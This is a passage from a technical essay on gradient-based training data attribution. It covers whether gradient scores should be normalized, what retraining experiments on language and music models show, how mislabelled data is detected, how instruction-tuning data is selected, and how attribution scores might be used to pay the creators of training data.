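With log-odds gradients, removing the top-ranked documents caused a larger drop than with the original version of each of the three methods, at every number of documents removed. For TRAK, the correction is to leave out the factor Q. The documents that Q had pushed down the ranking were therefore among those the model needed for its answers.

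This is the strongest retraining evidence against including the factor 1 − p in the score for language models. The first-order formula includes that factor, but leaving it out improved the top-ranked lists, so the effects of deleting documents one at a time do not add up to the effect of deleting many. Redundancy would produce this result, because several abstracts can support the same fact, though the experiment does not isolate that cause.

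Scoring only the top ten tokens mattered much less here than in the test with invented functions. With log-odds gradients, it changed the drop in accuracy by at most six percentage points in either direction. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* suggests that the benefit depends on how widely the evidence is spread within a document.

None of the three methods divides by the norm of a document's gradient, so the results support changing the loss but do not show whether normalizing would help. Chang and colleagues got better tail-patch scores with unit-length gradients, but those scores measure the effect of one extra training step on a text, not the effect of training without it.

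### Clips that matter to every output

The remaining correction subtracts what a training example contributes to every output, which assumes that this shared part is of no interest. Han and colleagues tested whether the shared part is real. They split each music clip's scores into global, group and specific parts, as described earlier. They removed the 3,000 clips with the highest global scores from the 30,000 training clips and fine-tuned the music model again. For comparison, they fine-tuned it without 3,000 random clips, using the same random seed. They then measured the likelihood each retrained model assigned to the 480 pieces the original model had generated.

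In all four models, retraining without the top global clips lowered the average log-likelihood per token more than retraining without random clips. For clips chosen by dot product, the extra drop was 0.0018 in the small MusicGen model, 0.0009 in the large one, 0.0149 in InspireMusic-Base and 0.0117 in InspireMusic-1.5B. Over a piece of 2,000 tokens, a drop of 0.0018 per token adds up to 3.6, which makes the piece about 36 times less likely.

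So the clips that rank high for all outputs do help the model produce all of them, and their high rank is accurate. Subtracting the global part of the scores removes these clips from the list even though they have a measurable effect. Someone who wants to know what made one piece different from the others may still prefer the subtracted scores, but a payment scheme based only on those scores would pay nothing for the clips' effect on all outputs.

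The size of the global part of the scores does not reliably indicate its effect. The global part is several times larger in the dot-product scores than in TRAK's, yet removing the clips that TRAK ranked highest by global score had the larger effect. In the small and large MusicGen models, the drop was 0.0034 and 0.0024, respectively, about twice and almost three times the drop for the dot product. In InspireMusic-1.5B, it was 0.0188, compared with 0.0117 for the dot product. TRAK therefore seems to identify the clips behind the shared part more accurately.

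Han and colleagues also removed the top clips for each of the 12 clusters of generated pieces and for each of 12 prompts. In both tests, the targeted pieces lost more likelihood on average than comparable pieces. With TRAK scores on the small MusicGen model, removing a cluster's top clips reduced that cluster's likelihood more than any other cluster's in all 12 cases. The same happened in 10 of 12 cases for InspireMusic-Base.

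Han and colleagues removed a tenth of the data at a time, and three thousand clips with a real average effect could easily include a few that rank high only by accident. The global scores in these models also depend on gradient direction and hardly at all on gradient norm. For both reasons, the results do not show that a handful of extreme outliers belong at the top of every list. Han and colleagues also did not test lists from gradient cosine, which puts the clips in almost the same order as the dot product does.

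### Random subsets instead of top-ranked lists

Removing the highest-ranked examples tests only the top of the ranking, whereas the linear datamodeling score, which earlier work used to evaluate TRAK, covers all of it. An experimenter draws many random subsets of the training data, each often half the size of the full set, and trains a model on each. The attribution method predicts each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs.

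This test and the removal test can lead to opposite conclusions about normalization. If each example in the regression with 100 copies and 10 lone examples is put into a subset with probability one half, the subset contains about 50 copies, give or take 5. The first parameter is about 0.98 with either 45 or 55 copies, so the copies hardly affect the differences between subsets. Each lone example in the subset adds 0.025 to the prediction, so the number of lone examples accounts for nearly all of the variation.

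Summed influence scores therefore correlate with the outputs at about 1.00. The correlation for summed gradient cosines is about 0.06, because the cosines give the copies nearly all the weight. Yet removing the gradient-cosine list lowers the prediction three times as much once the list covers the whole group. Random subsets almost never leave out an entire group of similar examples, so testing on them doesn't measure the group's combined effect.

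In this regression, the influence function better predicts how the model would behave after losing a random half of its data, while gradient cosine is better at finding the group of examples the model needs to make its prediction. A single accuracy measure would favor only one method, so a general claim about raw or normalized scores on real models requires retraining both on random halves of the data and without the top-ranked examples.

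## Cleaning and selecting training data

Engineers use gradient scores to decide which examples a model should train on, and how they need to treat gradient length depends on the goal. To find wrong labels in a dataset, they want the examples with the longest gradients ranked first, but to choose data that teaches a model a particular skill, they need to keep those examples from outranking the useful ones.

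### Finding wrong labels by self-influence

Cleaning does not require a test input, because self-influence, an example's score on itself, is enough to rank a dataset. For TracIn, it is

self-influence(i) = Σ_k η_k ||g_i||², with the gradient taken at checkpoint k

so the ranking depends only on the length of the gradients. Mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients, so Pruthi and colleagues expect them to come first.

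They tested this in 2020 with ResNet-56, an image classifier, on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR10. They trained the network on the correct labels, and then, for 10% of the photographs, replaced the label with the wrong class that this network scored highest. The errors were therefore plausible, such as a cat that resembles a dog being labeled "dog". Training on the corrupted data lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%.

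The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and the representer point method. A random order would contain 20%. Correcting the wrong labels in a given fraction of each ranking also improved test accuracy more with TracIn than with the other two methods.

The network reached 99.6% accuracy on the corrupted training set, so it had memorized nearly all the wrong labels by the end of training. Influence functions and representer points use only the final model, in which memorized photographs have small gradients. TracIn also used earlier checkpoints, starting at epoch 30 of 270, and different checkpoints exposed different errors. The top of the ranking contained more mislabelled deer and frogs at epoch 30 and more mislabelled trucks at epoch 150.

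Memorization probably explains only part of TracIn's lead. TracIn also did best on MNIST, where a smaller network reached just 89.9% accuracy on the corrupted training set and so had probably not learned most of the wrong labels. In that test, the influence function used a randomized approximation of the inverse Hessian, which gave noisy scores.

Gradient cosine cannot rank training examples by self-influence, because the cosine of a gradient with itself is ||g_i||² / ||g_i||² = 1, whether the example is correct, mislabelled or garbled. Adding checkpoints does not help, because GAS then gives every example the same score, the sum of the learning rates. GAS found the planted digits in Hammoudeh and Lowd's test by comparing them with a test image, not with themselves. ℓ-relative influence still works because it divides by only one example's term. An example's ℓ-relative influence on itself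 is therefore the square root of its self-influence, which gives the same ranking.

### Wrong labels and rare examples

A high self-influence shows that an example is unusual or badly predicted, but not whether its label is wrong. In linear regression, self-influence divided by n is 2e²h, where e is the residual and h the leverage, so two very different examples can have the same value:

| Training example | Residual | Leverage | 2e²h |
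|---|---|---|---|
| Common input, wrong target | 3 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Rare input, correct target | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

In classifiers, too, a large gradient can come from either a wrong label or a rare example with a correct label. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.05 to the given labels of two photographs, one of an ordinary dog with the wrong label and one of a rare breed with the correct label. The two residuals have about the same norm, so if the activations have equal norms, the last-layer gradients also have about the same norm. Feldman and Zhang's results suggest that deleting both photographs would be a mistake, because some rare images determine how a model classifies the few test images that resemble them.

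In the CIFAR10 test, 5,000 photographs had wrong labels. TracIn's 10,000 highest-ranked photographs included more than 4,000 of them, so between 5,000 and 6,000 had correct labels. Pruthi and colleagues assume that a person will inspect the list, in which case the correctly labeled photographs only waste the inspector's time. Deleting the whole list would remove more correctly labeled photographs than mislabeled ones.

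Examples can also have high self-influence in data without planted errors. When Pruthi and colleagues trained a network to predict California house prices, the examples with high self-influence came from densely populated places and those with low self-influence from sparsely populated ones. They interpret high self-influence as a sign of memorization, which they consider reasonable where there are many houses.

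The direction of the gradient can separate the two photographs of dogs if the engineer has some trusted examples. The ordinary dog labelled "cat" has a gradient roughly opposite to those of correctly labelled dogs, so its score against them is negative. The rare dog has a positive score against trusted photographs of its own breed, or should have a score close to zero if the trusted set contains none. Removing only the examples with the most negative scores would therefore tend to keep the rare dog.

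### When finding more errors gives a worse model

In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) look for training examples whose removal improves the model, without using trusted examples or a curvature matrix. They assume that most training examples help a trained model and a small minority harm it, so the gradients of the harmful ones should be outliers. They compute each training example's gradient, run an outlier detector on the gradients, remove the flagged examples and retrain.

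One experiment compared detectors on a small artificial problem with two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. The training set had 250 points, 20 of them with wrong labels, and the test set had 100. The simplest detector flags the points with the longest gradients. Another, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the gradients at random and flags points whose gradients end up alone after a few splits, so it also takes gradient direction into account. The table shows how often each method correctly classified points as outliers or not, and the accuracy of a small neural network retrained without the flagged points.

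| Method | Detection accuracy | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 90% |
| Influence function, exact Hessian | 90% | 90% |
| Self-influence, approximate Hessian | 90% | 87% |
| Gradient length | 98% | 87% |
| Isolation forest | 96% | 96% |

Flagging nothing would give a detection accuracy of 92%, because 230 of the 250 labels are correct. Both influence-based rows in the table have lower accuracy.

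Gradient length detected the errors best, yet the retrained network did worse than the original. Gradient length was wrong about only five points. If these were correct points near the boundary between the crescents, where a network is least certain, removing them could have shifted the boundary. However, the drop from 90% to 87% is only three test points, so it could be chance. The isolation forest's gain of six points is also weak evidence. Gradients in a problem with two input dimensions may also be much easier to separate than those of a large model.

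### Wrong labels in language-model fine-tuning

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, ran a larger test on four language models with 355 million to 7 billion parameters. They took eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and flipped 20% of the training labels, so the "detrimental" examples in their test are mislabelled rather than unsafe. After fine-tuning a model on this data, they scored each training example against a validation set, removed the 30% with the lowest scores and fine-tuned again from the same starting point. They repeated each configuration with ten random seeds.

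The experiments used at most 4,500 training examples per dataset. At that size, 900 examples would have wrong labels and removing 30% would discard 1,350, so even a perfect ranking would remove 450 correctly labeled ones.

The comparison included the dot product, gradient cosine and DataInf, an approximate influence function for models fine-tuned with LoRA. Each score came from one group of layers at a time. They compared configurations in pairs, on the same dataset and seed, and report how often each one won:

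- On RoBERTa-Large, DataInf did best with a win rate of 0.70, followed by cosine with 0.56 and the dot product with 0.51.
- On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, cosine and DataInf shared first place, and the dot product came next.
- On Mistral 7B, DataInf and the dot product were in the top group, and cosine came next.
- On Llama-3.2 1B, no score beat random removal. The best, DataInf, had the same win rate of 0.64.

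Whether cosine or dot product performed better depended on the model. The choice of layers also mattered, and on Mistral the best layers gave 10% to 15% higher accuracy than the worst. On Llama, mislabelled examples gathered at both ends of the ranking, so many of them were scored as helpful.

Averaging scores over validation examples reintroduces gradient-norm bias on the validation side, because the long gradient of one badly predicted example can outweigh many others. Vitel and Chhabra also tried voting, in which each validation example gives k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next lowest, and so on. They then removed the training examples with the most votes. Voting gives every validation example equal weight, but a training example with a long gradient can still collect many votes because its scores tend to be among the lowest or highest.

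On Mistral, voting generally improved the dot product and DataInf but made cosine worse. This may be because the length of the training gradient pushes mislabelled examples to the extremes of dot-product lists, where they receive votes, while cosine ignores gradient length. The best values of k on Qwen fit this explanation. The dot product and DataInf detected the most errors when k was between 10 and 50, while cosine needed a larger k.

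Here too, the share of wrong labels removed only partly predicted the retrained model's accuracy. With averaged scores, the correlation between the two was between 0.4 and 0.7 across methods on RoBERTa, Llama and Mistral.

### Searching for a known fault

If an engineer already knows what kind of bad example to look for, such as toxic answers, the search has a reference set. Gradient length is then no longer the main clue, because a model may predict toxic answers as accurately as polite ones.

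In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) hid 66 toxic examples in each of two pools of 10,000 ordinary conversations and ranked the examples in each pool by their similarity to a toxic reference set. The target model was Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.007 for a random order.

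| Method | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| LESS (gradient cosine) | 0.659 | 0.758 |
| DataInf | 0.152 | 0.176 |
| BM25 keyword search | 0.292 | 0.295 |

DataInf, which did well at finding wrong labels, did worse than keyword search here. It does not scale gradients to length 1, but it also differs from LESS in its approximate inverse Hessian, so the gap between the two methods does not isolate the effect of normalizing. Kachler and colleagues say they work with cosines because the cosine avoids giving too much weight to examples with long gradients and because estimates of the inverse Hessian can be unstable.

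### Choosing data for a target task

Xia and colleagues introduced LESS in 2024 to select data for instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a language model to respond to requests. An engineer supplies examples that represent a target task. LESS computes gradients for the LoRA parameters, takes the cosine similarity between each candidate's gradient and those of the target examples, combines the results over several checkpoints and keeps the top 5% of the pool. The selections that Xia and colleagues released contain 13,533 of 270,679 examples for each target.

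Ranking by cosine keeps long gradients from dominating. For example, suppose that 1% of the pool has gradients ten times as long as the rest, and that all cosines with the target follow the same normal distribution around zero. Ranking by dot product would put about 43% of the long-gradient examples in the top 5%, where they would fill about 9% of the places. Ranking by cosine, they would fill 1%. The long-gradient examples are no more relevant than the others, so most of the places they gain are wasted.

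Even with cosine similarity, gradient-based selection does not always beat random selection. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* acknowledges that data chosen this way often raises benchmark scores, but cites later work in which LESS did not outperform random selection from very large pools. It also cites evidence that influence scores in LESS still correlate with answer length.

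### Answer format

*Form Over Content* examines what a gradient's direction represents once its length is removed. Xia and colleagues had written that their gradients identify examples that demonstrate the required reasoning skills. This is hard to check on ordinary benchmarks because tests of similar skills often share a format. Factual knowledge tests, for example, tend to be multiple-choice.

To separate the two, the experimenters wrote questions from five benchmarks, including school mathematics, trivia and predicting the output of code, in seven answer formats. Each format was a binary judgment, a choice among four options, or a short JSON record. They took 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets and computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone. For any two datasets, they then averaged the cosines between the gradients of every pair of examples, one from each dataset.

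The average depends on how noisy each dataset's gradients are, so they corrected for noise:

corrected cosine(A, B) = average cosine between A and B / √(c_A × c_B)

where c_A is the average cosine between different examples within dataset A. If two datasets have internal averages of 0.25 and 0.16 and an average cosine of 0.08 with each other, the corrected value is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between datasets with different tasks but the same type of answer. It was near 0 between datasets with the same task but different types of answer, no higher than between datasets that shared neither. A mathematics question answered with a letter resembled a trivia question answered with a letter, but not the same mathematics question in true-or-false form. The pattern held for models from four families with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early in pretraining to the end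 of instruction tuning.

One likely cause is that only the answer contributes to the loss. When the answer is a single letter, much of the gradient may reflect picking one option from a list, regardless of the question. The exact letters cannot fully explain the alignment, because answers labelled A to D and 1 to 4 belong to the same aligned group, and the experimenters left out the parameters tied to individual tokens.

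They also checked the selections that Xia and colleagues had released for three target benchmarks. Multiplying each format's share of the pool by how far the selection over-represents it gives its approximate share of the selection:

| Target benchmark | Answer format | Share of the pool | Over-representation | Share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | about 3% |
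| BBH (reasoning) | Chain of thought | 3.2% | 2.4 times | about 8% |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | about 48% |

Each selection leans towards the target's own format, although the pool contained no data from any of the targets. But the largest ratio covers only roughly 450 of the 13,533 examples chosen for MMLU. The bigger change for MMLU was in long answers, which make up 68% of the pool but only about 14% of the selection. The figure for BBH falls from 2.4 to 1.7 under a broader definition of a chain of thought, an answer that spells out its reasoning.

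The selections are weaker evidence than the 35 datasets because format and content still vary together in the pool. For instance, an option-letter example may also test the factual knowledge that MMLU requires. Choosing examples in the target's format may be correct if the only goal is a higher benchmark score, since practice with the format can help, but it is a problem for someone who wants the model to reason better on questions of every form.

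Normalizing does not cause this format bias. Dividing by the norms leaves the gradients' directions unchanged, so the dot product has the same preference, plus the effect of differences in length. The preference resembles the shared direction in the music models, which cosine also did not remove. A correction would have to act on directions, as TrackStar's query matrix does. *Form Over Content* suggests learned parameter weights as another possible correction but does not test them.

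### Paying for training data

The problems of gradient length and shared direction both matter when attribution scores decide who gets paid. Han and colleagues describe two kinds of proposal for paying the people whose work trains a generative model. Some legal scholars favour a general payment for training on copyrighted works, or a lump sum based on the provider's revenue. European author societies have proposed payment when a work influences a particular output, which requires a way to measure that influence.

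The table uses the small model from the first section to show how much the choice of score could matter. It gives the outlier's share if a service split the payment for each output among the three training examples in proportion to their positive scores.

| Score | Outlier's share for q1 | Outlier's share for q2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 86% | 89% |
| Gradient cosine | 38% | 44% |
| Dot product minus the example's average | 0% | 67% |
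| Gradient cosine minus the example's average | 0% | 17% |

When payments are based on raw scores, the same work earns most of the money for two unrelated outputs. The argument for paying for it is that it did affect both, and the retraining tests on the music models found a real effect of this kind.

The argument against such a payment is that it does not depend on the output that earned it. If the owner of a recording gets the same share whether a customer requests folk or techno, the payment is in effect a fee for training. Where large gradients raise a score, paying by raw scores could also reward people for supplying recordings that a model predicts poorly. The results from the music models can't show whether this would happen, because all the clips had the same duration.

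Payments based on raw scores can also be too low for people whose work resembles that of many others. In the regression with 100 identical examples and 10 lone ones, the influence function assigns about 93% of the total score to the lone examples, although the prediction depends far more on the copies. Musicians in a crowded genre could be in the same position as the copies, because the model may depend on them as a group even though any one of them is replaceable.

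Han and colleagues' decomposition would allow two payments, a general one based on the global part and one for each output based on the specific part. Their retraining tests support both. In the small MusicGen model, removing the 3,000 clips with the highest specific dot-product scores for one prompt lowered the log-likelihood of that prompt's outputs by 0.0059 per token more than that of other outputs in the same cluster, about three times the drop for all outputs after removing the top global clips. In InspireMusic-1.5B, the figure for the specific clips was 0.0098, slightly less than for the global ones. Because the specific and global figures use different baselines, they can't determine how to divide the money between the two payments, and the balance evidently varies between models.

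The specific part depends on how outputs are grouped, so a service would have to fix the grouping before anyone knew who would gain from it.
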